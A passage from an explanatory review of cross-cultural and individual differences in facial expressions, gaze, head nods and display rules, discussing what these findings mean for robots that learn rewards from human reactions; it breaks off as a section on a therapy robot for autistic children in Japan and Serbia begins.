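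The meta-analysis couldn't show how much the answer format contributed, because nearly all the studies had people choose from a list of emotions. Its result still matters for training data. American annotators will probably make more mistakes labeling Japanese faces than American ones, and a network trained on their labels will learn those mistakes.

### Sorting faces without emotion words

Gendron and colleagues tested the effect of the answer format. Their participants were 54 Himba, semi-nomadic herders from two remote villages in north-western Namibia, and nearly 70 visitors to a science museum in Boston. Everyone received 36 photographs of six African Americans, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral expression. Half of each group sorted the photographs into as many piles as they liked, so that all the people pictured in a pile felt the same thing. The other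 half did the same task but also heard the six emotion words, which the experimenters repeated as they sorted.

The researchers then counted how often people had put each pair of photographs in the same pile, and used the counts to divide the photographs into six clusters.

| Group | Faces with their own cluster, free sorting | Faces with their own cluster, emotion words supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Smiling, scowling, wide-eyed, neutral | All six |
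| Himba | Smiling, wide-eyed, mostly neutral | Smiling, wide-eyed |

The groups also described their piles differently. In the free-sorting condition, Americans averaged 4.5 emotion words, such as "sadness", and 0.8 descriptions of actions, such as "laughing" or "looking at something". Himba participants averaged 0.8 emotion words and 2.4 descriptions of actions. An interpreter translated the Himba answers into English.

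Gendron and colleagues conclude that people use learned concepts to perceive emotions in faces. Their results show a clear difference between cultures and a less clear effect of emotion words. They scored consistency as the share of photographs from each emotion category placed in piles where that category dominated. Himba participants averaged 50% and Americans 67%. Hearing emotion words raised the average across both groups only from 54% to 59%, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

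The Himba also grouped the smiling faces together without being given any emotion words. Gendron and colleagues suggest that they may have been sorting by pleasantness, since the smile was the only positive expression in the set, so it is unclear whether they recognised happiness. A robot learning a reward function may only need to tell pleasant from unpleasant. But the smiles were posed, and the results don't show when Himba people smile.

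*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two further studies in northern Tanzania, which also found little evidence of universal emotion perception. People seem to agree much more when they are given a long list of emotion words in their own language. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), 5,833 participants in six countries copied expressions from photographs and rated each one on 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers found 28 patterns of facial movement with a distinct meaning in at least one country. Twelve of them, including the patterns for anger, joy, pain and boredom, had matching meanings in all six. The countries were very different, but the study again supplied the emotion words, so it can't show whether participants would have thought of the faces in those terms.

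### The face that observers expect

Photographs of posed faces limit an experiment to expressions its designers already had in mind. *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal* (Jack, Garrod and colleagues, 2012) avoided this limit by generating faces at random. In each trial, a computer chose a few of 42 facial movements, gave each a random speed and strength, and combined them in a 1.25-second animation. The observer named one of six emotions or answered "don't know". Fifteen Western and 15 East Asian observers each judged 4,800 animations.

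If an observer answers "angry" unusually often when the animation includes lowered eyebrows, then lowered eyebrows are probably part of how that observer expects an angry person to look. Jack and colleagues repeated this calculation for every movement and emotion to reconstruct the six faces that each observer expected. The faces that Western observers expected formed six clearly separate groups. Those that East Asian observers expected overlapped, and they showed emotion more through the eyes and upper face, while the Western ones showed it more through the mouth. The University of Glasgow reported that early movement around the eyes also signalled strong emotion to the East Asian observers.

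The overlap could come partly from the answer format. People who don't divide emotions into exactly these six categories would have to spread their judgements over labels that fit badly. Disa Sauter and Frank Eisner also suggested that East Asian observers may have understood the English emotion words less uniformly. In *Reply to Sauter and Eisner* (2013), Jack and colleagues answered that these observers had all reached a minimum score on a standard English test. But someone can speak English well and still use "disgust" for a somewhat different range of feelings. Jack's group later modelled more than 60 emotions in both cultures, which reduces the problem of having too few labels. Again, the results did not fit six universal expressions.

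Discover objected that the strong title goes beyond the data, because the basic distinctions between emotions seemed largely intact in both groups. The study also recorded only expectations. An East Asian observer might expect anger to show in the eyes because people around her show it there, or because they hide it everywhere else. A network trained on real reactions could learn only from what remained visible.

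Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, studied how people on the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea interpret facial expressions. Members of the research team spoke the local language and had done long fieldwork there. They asked adolescents to match photographs of faces to emotions, to social motives such as threatening someone, or to both. Agreement was generally much lower than in Western samples, but many of the Trobrianders matched the gasping face, with wide eyes and parted lips, to anger and threat. Western observers usually see it as fear and submission. When the researchers asked in a second study who was threatening to attack, Trobrianders chose the gasping face, while Spaniards chose the scowl.

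Offering "threat" as an option matters because earlier experiments had mostly offered only emotions, so an observer who saw a threat would have had to call it "anger" or choose something else. Suttie (2017) reports that Sauter questioned how consistent the results are with the team's other study of the same year, *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies*, which included 68 Trobriand children and adolescents and 113 from Spain. Boston College reported that traditional Trobriand objects have portrayed the gasping face as a threat since the 19th century, which gives the threat interpretation some independent support.

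These experiments don't show when Trobrianders gasp. If a robot is about to drop a plate and its owner gasps, the robot should probably stop whether the gasp expresses fear or a threat, though the difference would matter more for what the robot does next.

### What people do with their faces

Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, carried out the largest study so far of the facial expressions people produce, using six million public videos from 144 countries. English-speaking raters in India labelled the expressions in 186,744 short clips, choosing from a list of emotion words. A neural network learned to predict their labels from the face, and the researchers kept the 16 expressions it predicted best. For three million videos, a second network used the images and text to identify the situation, with 653 categories such as weddings,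 fireworks and practical jokes. For the other three million, a network used only titles and descriptions, so that the faces couldn't influence its answers.

Each of the 16 expressions was associated with similar situations around the world. For example, faces labelled "awe" were more common at fireworks, and those labelled "triumph" at sporting events. Cowen and a co-author explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) that 12 world regions shared about 70% of the pattern of associations between expressions and situations. Neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones.

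The raters' culture affects this result because one group labelled the training clips, so the network applied the same standard to every region. If people in Brazil and Korea used the same movement for different feelings, it would get the same label in both countries. The labels therefore describe how faces look to English speakers in India. This would be acceptable for a reaction mapping, which could call an expression "number 7" instead of "triumph". But the analysis would miss any movement that matters in Korea if the raters overlooked it. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. The raters had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl", so their beliefs about emotion may have entered the model.

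The raters also saw the surroundings, because the interface highlighted one face in an ordinary video. They may sometimes have chosen "triumph" because they could see a stadium. The network received only the face, which limits the problem, but a face at a sporting event can still appear in a helmet or under floodlights.

A shared association can also be weak. Suppose a certain laugh appears in 6% of practical-joke videos and 3% of other videos in every country. The association would be consistent worldwide, but most people in the practical-joke videos would not be laughing that way. The situation is also a poor reference label for reward, because some people at a sporting event are on the losing side. Cowen told Scientific American that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture and a more negative one in another. Cosmos reported that faces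 labelled "pain" also appeared with music, and most of those people were presumably enjoying themselves.

In smaller production studies, researchers know more about what happened to each person. Gallant and colleagues conclude from their review that people in different cultures make largely similar spontaneous expressions, while posed expressions differ more. For example, one study of 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics found that first reactions to winning or losing were similar across cultures. Cultural differences appeared within a few seconds, as athletes from some countries masked their feelings more than those from others.

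If this timing holds for milder events, a robot might understand a stranger better by reading the first second of their reaction. But an Olympic final provokes much stronger feelings than a misplaced mug, and a mild first reaction may be invisible.

"Largely similar" also leaves out differences that matter to a machine. Of the 14 studies in the review that recorded only spontaneous expressions, eight found some cultural difference, mostly in how often or how strongly people made an expression. These differences can be a detail to psychologists looking for universal expressions, but they can determine whether a reaction mapping is correct, as with the different smile rates of persons A and B.

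Facial expressions can be similar across cultures and still not show which emotion someone feels. Researchers held the arms of 11-month-old American, Japanese and Chinese babies to make them angry and showed them a growling toy gorilla to frighten them. Babies in all three groups reacted in much the same way, but no particular facial expression clearly went with fear or anger.

### How often the expected face appears

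In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They considered how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion and how often they make it when they don't. They concluded that people make the expected face more often than chance, but that expressions vary greatly across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation.

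In 2026 Barrett said that people in the United States scowl about 35% of the time when they are angry, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or bright light. Suppose someone is angry with a robot 5% of the time, and scowls in 35% of those moments and 10% of all others. Only 16% of that person's scowls would then occur when they were angry.

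Ekman's supporters have replied that critics exaggerate the claim of universality. The Paul Ekman Group wrote that Darwin claimed it only for a set of expressions he had studied. An article listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* notes that these supporters also accept that real expressions can vary considerably from the standard ones. A low rate could partly reflect mild anger or display rules, the learned norms about which feelings to show. The psychologist Jessica Tracy, quoted by Suttie, points to people blind from birth, who can produce a recognisable display of pride without ever having seen one. This is good evidence that people don't learn every expression by watching others, but an innate expression can still appear too rarely for a machine to rely on it.

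Machine learning has not settled the dispute, as Barrett argued again in Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). According to the article, software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the software had to divide its rating among a fixed list of emotions, much as participants in a forced-choice experiment must pick from a list.

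### Similar movements at different strengths

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful evidence for moving a reaction mapping from one country to another. Participants in North America, Europe, Japan and a few other places watched 2,185 short, emotional videos and reported in English or Japanese what they felt. These reports gave the study a reference label from the people on camera, which the study of public videos lacked. The participants' webcams recorded 45,231 reactions. American raters and a network trained on labels by English speakers in India then described each reaction with 102 measures, such as how amused the person looked.

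The researchers trained one model on American viewers and another on Japanese viewers, each using the viewers' average expressions to predict the average feeling that a video evoked. They then applied each model to faces from the other country.

| Training data | Test data | Correlation | Correlation after adjusting for intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 0.70 | – |
| Japan | United States | 0.54 | 0.61 |
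| Japan | Japan | 0.80 | – |
| United States | Japan | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The American model was useless in Japan without an adjustment. For each of the 102 measures, the researchers subtracted the country's average and divided by the country's standard deviation, which describes how much the values vary. After this adjustment, a slight smile among people who rarely smile broadly counts about as much as a broad smile elsewhere.

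Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% stronger in the United States, Canada and Europe than in Japan, while a few others were slightly stronger in Japan. The relative strengths that the American model had learned were therefore wrong for Japan. The model would probably still have worked if every expression had been weaker there by the same proportion.

Cowen and colleagues conclude that expressions have largely similar meanings in these countries, but that people display them with different intensity. This is a good answer to the strongest claims of cultural variation, but it is less conclusive for the world as a whole, since only 61 people took the Japanese survey and nobody there was isolated from Western media. The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in a pilot had held back. The recorded expressions are therefore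 partly deliberate, like those of the museum visitors who trained Mario. Cowen also founded Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expressions.

The high correlations depend on averaging over many viewers. From a single person's reaction, the models predicted the average feeling with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, partly because people felt different things about the same video. The researchers estimated that about 70% of what expressions revealed about reported feelings was specific to the individual. This is encouraging for personal robots, which are meant to learn what each person likes, but it is hard to distinguish differences in what people like from differences in how they show it.

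The adjustment needs no reference labels, only enough recordings to calculate an average and a spread. A robot could make the same adjustment for one person, but participants in every country in the study saw the same videos, so differences in their average expressions could not come from what they watched. A cook whose robot often fails, by contrast, will frown a lot because of those failures. If the robot subtracts her average frown, it will treat her usual annoyance as neutral and a slightly smaller frown as approval.

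People from different cultures may also show the intensity of an emotion in different parts of the face. Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* that some facial movements indicate which emotion a person has and others indicate how strong it is. If a system measures intensity mainly from the mouth, rescaling its measurements won't recover intensity that people show with their eyes.

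### Three accounts of facial expressions

In *The Great Expressions Debate*, Scarantino (2015) brought together defenders of the three main theories. Each theory is compatible with most of these results, but their defenders disagree about what a face reveals.

Basic emotion theorists hold that humans evolved a set of emotions, each with typical causes, bodily changes and facial movements. In their view, a scowl is a sign of anger because the same evolved response tends to produce both. Culture affects when people show or hide an expression and how strongly they show it, and it adds small local differences in the expressions themselves. Ekman's version has a handful of basic emotions. Cowen and Dacher Keltner agree that people share expressions for specific emotions, but they distinguish more than 20 emotions, which can blend into one another, and they reject a one-to-one match between face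 and feeling.

The behavioural ecology view, which Alan Fridlund developed and Carlos Crivelli extended, treats expressions as tools for influencing other people. A person can smile to invite someone to stay or play, or scowl to warn them off, with or without feeling a corresponding emotion. The expression indicates where the person wants the interaction to go, so it should depend on who is present. One study in Gallant and colleagues' review partly fits this view. Chinese boys playing a computer game smiled more intensely in a team than alone, but Dutch boys did not.

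Barrett and other psychological constructionists hold that "anger" covers many different states, in which a person may scowl, laugh, cry or sit still, depending on what the situation calls for. Observers interpret these movements using the context and the emotion concepts they have learned. As Barrett put it in 2026, movements of the face and body "have relational meaning" instead of a built-in emotional one. Aleix Martinez, a co-author of the 2019 review, gave an example in The Swaddle's *Why We Really Shouldn’t Be Training AI to Decipher Facial Expressions*. People who saw a closely cropped photograph of a shouting man thought he was furious, but the full picture showed that he was a footballer celebrating a goal.

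### Predictions for a machine that names no emotion

The EMPATHIC network learned directly from faces and rewards, without classifying a face as showing anger, a threat or something else. Training a network this way avoids forced choices between emotion words. If the rewards come from pay or known outcomes, it also avoids the errors of annotators from another culture. The three accounts differ on how widely the learned patterns would hold.

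If basic emotion theory is right, the network should learn a few widely shared signs of pleasure and displeasure without labels for them. Its mapping should work on new people, including those in other countries, once it adjusts for intensity and display rules. It should work best on sudden, strong reactions, before people control their faces. The recovery of the American model in Japan supports this prediction. The error detectors that performed near chance on new people count against it, though few of those people may have reacted strongly to the short videos they watched.

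On the behavioural ecology view, the network would mainly learn how people try to influence whoever is watching. A mapping trained on people sitting alone, as in EMPATHIC, should become less accurate when a friend joins them, even if the person and the task stay the same. The coffee robot's visitors provide some support for this view, since everyone in a group reacted to errors but some people on their own did not. Reactions should also change once users notice that the machine responds. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted doors in its Beijing office that opened when someone smiled, which gave people a reason to smile whatever their mood. A designer who accepts this view might train the network to predict what the user wants next, such as "stop" or "carry on", instead of the value of what just happened.

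Constructionists would expect the network to learn a rule that holds only for certain people in a certain situation. Leaving out emotion names would remove one source of error, but the same movement could still accompany reward in one task and loss in another. Adjusting for intensity would not solve this. The network would need information about what had happened, what the person was trying to do and what they expected. This prediction fits Liu and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when familiar people reacted to new errors. EMPATHIC's transfer from the taxi to the robot arm counts somewhat against it, although that result pooled the reactions of 14 people.

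Researchers could test all three predictions by paying people in the United States and Japan to watch the same taxi game, some alone and some with a friend, and then a different game. Basic emotion theory predicts that a mapping learned in one country will work in the other after an adjustment for intensity. Fridlund and Crivelli's account predicts that accuracy will fall most when the social setting changes. Barrett's account predicts that accuracy will fall most when the game changes, unless the network also receives the events on the screen as input.

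## Differences in eye contact, gesture and expressiveness

Cowen and colleagues rescaled facial expressions country by country, which corrected for differences in how strongly people show what they feel. Rescaling doesn't help when the same signal means different things in different places, such as a sideways head movement that means "no" in Boston and "yes" in Sofia. It also treats everyone in a country alike, although people in the same country differ a great deal in how much they show.

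### Eye contact

In many Western countries, people expect others to look them in the eye in conversation. In Japan, looking away can be a sign of respect. *Attention to Eye Contact in the West and East* (Akechi, Senju and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey in which British and Italian respondents placed more importance on eye contact in conversation than respondents in Japan and Hong Kong did. Behaviour seems to follow these norms. According to *Cultural differences in joint attention and engagement in mutual gaze* (2023), Japanese people made less eye contact than Americans in business settings, and Chinese people made less than Canadians in doctor-patient conversations.

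Akechi and colleagues tested whether people from different cultures differ in their immediate reaction to eye contact or only in how they judge it. They seated 20 Finnish and 20 Japanese students opposite a woman from their own country, separated by a window that could switch from opaque to clear. The woman kept a neutral face while she looked straight at the student, looked to one side or closed her eyes.

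The immediate reactions were similar in both groups. The students' hearts slowed more when the woman made eye contact, which usually means that something has caught a person's attention, and they also found eye contact more arousing. When the students could close the window themselves, they kept it open for an average of 5.8 seconds if she was looking at them and 6.7 seconds if she wasn't, with no clear difference between the countries.

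The Japanese and Finnish students differed much more in their opinions of her. Compared with closed eyes, eye contact raised ratings of her anger on a seven-point scale by 1.35 points among the Japanese students and 0.40 among the Finns. It also made her seem less approachable to the Japanese students (by 1.85 points, again out of seven) and slightly more approachable to the Finns (by 0.60).

Akechi and colleagues conclude that cultural differences in eye contact come from norms, not from different bodily responses. This is plausible, but 40 people are too few to show that two groups respond identically. Heart rates also diverged when students controlled the window, rising in the Finnish group and falling in the Japanese group wherever the woman was looking. The researchers didn't track the students' eyes, so a student could have kept the window open while looking at her chin.

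These results matter for any robot with eyes. If it looks at its user while handing over a cup, a wary expression may be a reaction to the stare rather than to the cup. Users might not treat a robot's eyes like a person's, though. Senju, Vernetti and colleagues (2013), in *Cultural background modulates how we look at other persons’ gaze*, found that Japanese adults looked mainly at the eyes of an animated face, while British adults looked more at the mouth. Perhaps people look freely at an animation's eyes because they can't offend it.

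People also look away to think. In *Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder*, participants looked away from the experimenter 83% of the time while working out an answer, compared with 23% while listening and 21% while speaking. The pattern was similar in people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that often makes people unusually sociable, and in the comparison group.

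Where people look while thinking depends partly on culture. Anjanie McCarthy and colleagues asked Canadians, Trinidadians and Japanese people questions that required thought. The Japanese participants made the least eye contact and tended to look down, while the other two groups tended to look up. A robot that had learned from Canadians to treat lowered eyes as a sign of unhappiness could therefore think a Japanese person was unhappy when they were only concentrating.

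Looking away sometimes signals reluctance. *Off-camera gaze decreases evaluation scores in a simulated online job interview* (2024) cites recordings of three-way conversations in which speakers looked away during 68% of short, unwelcome answers, such as "dunno", but only 17.5% of short, welcome ones. If a robot asks, "Shall I start on the peppers?" and the cook looks away before answering, the robot should treat a refusal as more likely. But welcome answers were much more common overall, so 17 of the 32 short answers that people gave while looking away were still welcome.

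### Nods and head-shakes

In the EMPATHIC recordings, nods tended to follow good events. A mapping trained on those recordings could misclassify negative feedback as positive in Bulgaria, where people traditionally move their heads up and down to refuse and sideways to agree.

Andonova and Taylor (2012), in *Nodding in dis/agreement*, tested whether this convention also affects how people feel when they aren't communicating. In earlier experiments, Americans who nodded while listening to an editorial agreed with it more than those who shook their heads. If habit causes this effect, Bulgarians should show the reverse.

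The researchers asked 21 people in Sofia and 22 in Boston to follow coloured dots on a large screen by moving their heads. The dots moved vertically or horizontally, quickly or slowly. After each dot, participants rated how the colour made them feel, how much they liked it and how bright it was. The predicted reversal did not appear, and the study detected no difference between the groups in how the direction of movement affected their feelings. Speed did affect the groups differently. Bulgarians liked the colours more after slow movements than after fast ones (4.29 compared with 4.01 out of 7), while speed made no clear difference to how much Americans liked them.

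Andonova and Taylor report that slow movement in both directions also improved the Bulgarians' mood, but their published averages show this only for sideways movement. The Bulgarians' mood ratings were higher after fast vertical movement than after slow vertical movement (4.66 against 4.26), so the result for speed is less certain than the paper suggests.

None of this casts doubt on the convention itself, because nobody in the experiment was saying yes or no. The researchers suggest that Bulgarians may have picked up the other convention from foreign media. If so, a robot in Sofia couldn't just reverse the meaning of every nod, since some users might use either convention, depending on whom or what they are addressing. It could ask a few questions whose answers it already knows, such as whether the user has just come home, and watch how the user's head moves. The known answers would label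 each movement as a yes or a no, but only for replies to questions. An unprompted nod while the user watches the robot work could still mean something else.

Listeners often nod without expressing agreement. *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction* reports that most of listeners' head gestures are nods, which show that they are still paying attention or have understood. Nods that start with an upward movement specifically signal understanding. *Phonetic differences between affirmative and feedback head nods in German Sign Language* (2024) describes showing attention or understanding as the most common function of nodding.

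How often listeners give such feedback varies between cultures. The linguist Senko Maynard compared casual conversations in Japanese and American English and found that Japanese listeners gave many more short responses, including nods. Suppose a robot explains its plan for dinner to two people, and one nods 20 times, after almost every phrase, while the other nods twice. If the first person nods just as often at plans she dislikes, the robot can't learn from her nods whether she wants the dinner, though it might learn a good deal from the other person's two.

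Nods are hard to count consistently. In a doctoral thesis, Gurion found that people agreed only moderately on what counts as a nod, even in clips that software had already picked out as nods. Laughter can move the head in a similar way. According to *Structure of nods in conversation* (2025), some researchers count a single movement up or down as a nod, while others require both. A comparison of two countries could therefore find a difference in nodding that comes only from how the nods were counted.

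### Display rules

Psychologists often explain cultural differences in expressiveness by display rules. Matsumoto (1990), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*, tried to predict these rules from how far a culture puts the group before the individual and how far it accepts differences in status. Americans and Japanese people rated how appropriate it was to show various emotions in different situations. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural display rules*, Americans found negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while Japanese participants found them more appropriate towards outsiders and people of lower status.

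If these rules also apply to robots, how openly someone frowns at a robot would depend on how they regard it. A Japanese user might frown freely at a robot they treat as a servant, but less if it came to seem like one of the family. An American user might do the opposite. Both could be equally annoyed throughout. This is speculative because Matsumoto's participants were thinking about people, but it shows why a single adjustment for "Japanese restraint" could fail.

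Matsumoto, Yoo and Fontaine (2008), in *Mapping expressive differences around the world*, gave a questionnaire about display rules to more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Across countries, people generally favoured controlling their expressions to some extent and showing more emotion to members of their own group than to outsiders. People in more individualistic countries favoured more open expression overall.

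Questionnaires of this kind record what people believe they should do. Someone who believes in hiding irritation may still roll their eyes when a robot keeps making the same mistake. There is also some evidence from behaviour, such as Olympic athletes from some countries masking their feelings within seconds of winning or losing. Matsumoto showed in 1993 that display rules also differ between ethnic groups within the United States, so a national average can hide differences between groups as well as between individuals.

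### Migration history

In *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity*, Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues (2015) offer a historical explanation for some of these norms. People who settle among strangers from many countries may share neither a language nor customs, so they have good reason to show clearly what they feel and want. In a population with a long common history, people can predict more of each other's feelings from the situation. The researchers propose that norms formed under these conditions lasted after the conditions changed.

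The researchers measured migration by counting the countries from which a population's ancestors have come since 1500. Canada has 63 source countries, Uruguay 35, Austria seven and Pakistan three. They then reanalysed the questionnaire data from 32 countries and found that populations with more source countries favoured more open expression (r = 0.50).

A correlation of 0.50 means that migration history statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation between the countries' averages. With only 32 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Migration history still predicted the norms when the analysis controlled for individualism, how often people move house and present-day ethnic diversity, although individualism and moving house also mattered. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Deep national history of immigration predicts wide cultural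 comfort displaying emotion* lists Greece, Japan, Poland and Nigeria among the countries with little historical diversity, so the pattern isn't simply a difference between East and West.

In a second study, Rychlowska and colleagues asked 726 people in nine countries why people in their culture smile. The answers fell into three groups: pleasure, friendliness and negotiating status, which includes smiling because one feels superior. The fewer source countries a country's population came from, the more weight its people gave to status (r = −0.82). If these beliefs are accurate, a smile at a clumsy robot is more likely to be mockery in some countries than in others. But nine countries is a very small sample, and three of them (Canada, New Zealand and the United States) share a dominant language and much of their settlement history.

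*Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* (Niedenthal, Rychlowska and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest study of actual behaviour, in which Girard and McDuff filmed 866,726 people in 31 countries as they watched advertisements. Of the national characteristics tested, migration history best predicted how much of the time people smiled. The advertisements may have been less entertaining to viewers in some countries, so Niedenthal and colleagues used a Gallup survey that asked people in 142 countries whether they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. The share who said yes ranged from 42% to 89%, and it was higher in countries whose populations came from more source countries (r = 0.32).

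A larger share of people in those countries also said they had enjoyed themselves (r = 0.38). People there may smile more readily at the same events, or they may have more to smile about. Niedenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a national average says about one person

Correlations between national averages don't show how much people differ within each country. Suppose two cultures of equal size differ in average expressiveness by half a standard deviation, and that expressiveness in each follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with the same spread.

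If two cultures' averages differ by *d* standard deviations, their distributions overlap by 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. With *d* = 0.5, the overlap is 2 × 0.401, or about 80%. Each culture's average then lies 0.25 standard deviations from the combined average, so the variance between cultures is 0.25², or 0.0625. The variance within each culture is 1, so culture accounts for 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%, of the total variance.

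| Gap between averages (standard deviations) | Overlap | Variance due to culture | Chance that a random person from the more expressive culture shows more than one from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 64% |
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 76% |
| 2 | 32% | 50% | 92% |

When national averages differ by half a standard deviation, guessing a user's expressiveness from nationality makes the typical error only 3% smaller than using the combined average for everyone.

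The correction makes readings less accurate for some people. Suppose a company builds a robot in the more reserved culture and raises its baseline for smile strength by half a standard deviation before selling it in the more expressive one. The new setting is more accurate for 60% of buyers and less accurate for the other 40%. For a woman who is one standard deviation less expressive than her country's average, the old setting overestimated her expressiveness by half a standard deviation, and the new one overestimates it by a full one. The robot is now more likely to mistake her faint smile of satisfaction for a lack of interest.

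Adjusting by country worked much better for Cowen and colleagues because they averaged over many viewers, which mostly cancels out individual differences. Those differences remain when a home robot reads one person's face.

Nationality can be more informative when the gap between countries is larger. The Finnish and Japanese students' ratings of anger during eye contact differed by about one standard deviation, but the samples were small, so this is only a rough estimate. Nationality would be even more useful for a convention that nearly everyone in a country follows. Head movements in Bulgaria may once have been such a convention.

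### Temperament, shyness and illness

Temperament accounts for some of the differences between people in the same culture. *A Survey on Personalized Affective Computing in Human-Machine Interaction* (Li, Waleed and Salam, 2023) cites evidence that extroverts speak more and gesture more often, while introverts tend to avoid eye contact. *The Influence of Shyness on the Scanning of Own- and Other-Race Faces* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2012) found that shyer adults spent less time looking at the eyes in photographs and more time just below them. In a study reported in The Swaddle's *How Extreme Self‑Focus Can Prevent ‘Shy’ People From Bonding With Others*, 150 people talked to an experimenter on Zoom, and the shyer ones were less likely to copy the experimenter's gestures and posture.

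A cook who looks away from a robot may be shy, polite, thinking or unhappy with the peppers. Knowing that she is shy makes the last explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

Shyness and culture are hard to separate. Kong, MacGowan and colleagues (2024), in *Observed Shyness-Related Behavioral Responses to a Self-Presentation Speech Task*, watched 74 Chinese and 189 Canadian children aged four to six give a short speech about themselves. The Chinese children looked away more, spoke for less time, and smiled and fidgeted less. However, 77% of them were boys, compared with 48% of the Canadian children, and the national differences in smiling and fidgeting depended on gender, so this imbalance could have enlarged or reduced the gap. Many of the behaviours were also unrelated to one another within each country. A child who looked away a lot didn't necessarily smile less, so an interpreter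 with a single "shyness" setting would miss how these behaviours vary separately.

*Shyness makes facial expressions seem more intense, but only in certain cultures* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent study of how people perceive facial expressions, rather than how they make them. Xiaoxue Kong and colleagues recruited 47 young adults in mainland China and 113 in Canada, of whom 59 were White and 54 were East Asian. They blended photographs of emotional and neutral faces to produce five levels of intensity, and asked participants to rate how intense each expression looked. In mainland China, shyer participants rated the expressions as more intense, whether happy, sad, angry or fearful. Neither Canadian group showed this pattern.

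The researchers suggest that the culture people live in matters alongside their ethnic background, but they studied small groups and didn't measure how far the East Asian Canadians had adopted Canadian norms. The result can't show whether shy people in China smile more or less than others. But if a company hires annotators in China to rate the strength of expressions, its labels may depend partly on how shy those annotators are. *Are cross-cultural shyness comparisons valid* found higher average shyness among Chinese young adults than among Canadian ones, after checking that the questionnaire worked similarly enough in both countries.

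Illness can weaken the link between feeling and expression much more severely. Parkinson's disease often reduces spontaneous facial movement, a symptom called hypomimia, without reducing what the person feels to the same degree. A delighted patient may look indifferent, both on camera and to other people. Comparing each expression with the patient's own average could help if small movements remain. But rescaling those movements also magnifies the camera's errors, and it can't help when the face doesn't move. For some patients, the robot would do better to rely on speech or a button. Li, Waleed and Salam note that few systems take medical information into account.

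### Changes within one person

An interpreter fitted to one person can still become inaccurate, because moods change and people behave differently with strangers and friends. SciTechDaily's *The Two Faces of Shyness* (2023) describes a study of 152 Canadian children aged seven and eight who had to give a speech. The results suggest that a small group was shy as a lasting trait, while a larger group felt shy only in certain situations.

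Asendorpf observed 99 children from the start of preschool to first grade. Their shyness towards strangers was very stable but did not impair their play with a familiar partner. According to Qatar Day's *Early Peer Relationships Shape How Children Express Emotions, Study Finds* (2026), researchers watched 291 children play with unfamiliar children at four points between the ages of two and five. The emotions the children showed depended considerably on the relationship between the two playmates as well as on temperament.

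Adults also change their behavior when they think someone is watching. *Effects of emotional content on social inhibition of gaze* (2023) cites an experiment in which people with few autistic traits looked less at an experimenter on video when they believed it was live than when they believed it was recorded. A robot's owner might behave differently after learning that a technician can see through its camera.

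These changes limit what personalisation can achieve. In the example of the two cultures, 94% of the variance lies within cultures. Suppose half of that comes from stable differences between people and half from mood, company and other temporary influences. Knowing a person's long-run average would then remove 53% of the total variance (6% for culture and 47% for the person), compared with 6% for knowing only their nationality. The other 47% would remain however long the robot spent measuring that average.

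A person's average may also shift as they get used to the robot. If the robot sets a shy user's baseline from her first session, it learns how she behaves around an unfamiliar machine. Two months later she may smile at it every morning out of habit, and the robot would mistake each smile for praise of the breakfast. It could detect the change by occasionally asking her about the food and comparing her answers with her smiles.

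## A therapy robot fitted to individual children in Japan and Serbia

The simplest way to fit an interpreter to a person is to measure that person's average. Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, went further by building a neural network with separate parts for each country, gender and child. They trained it on recordings of 35 autistic children, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, who each spent about 25 minutes with a therapist and a small humanoid robot called NAO. Several later projects on fitting interpreters to individuals built on this study.

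The sessions were meant to teach children to recognise emotions. The therapist showed a card with a facial expression and had the NAO robot act out the same emotion. The child then matched cards to the robot's poses and imitated the robot. Children who got that far also guessed how NAO would feel in a short story. A camera and microphone recorded the child, and a wristband measured heart rate, temperature, movement and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating.

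After the sessions, the network used these recordings to estimate valence (how pleasant the child's state was), arousal (how activated the child was) and engagement (how involved the child was in the activity), each on a scale from −1 to +1. The therapist controlled the robot throughout, so the study tested how well a machine could estimate the children's states, not whether this improved their therapy.

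### Why one model fits these children badly

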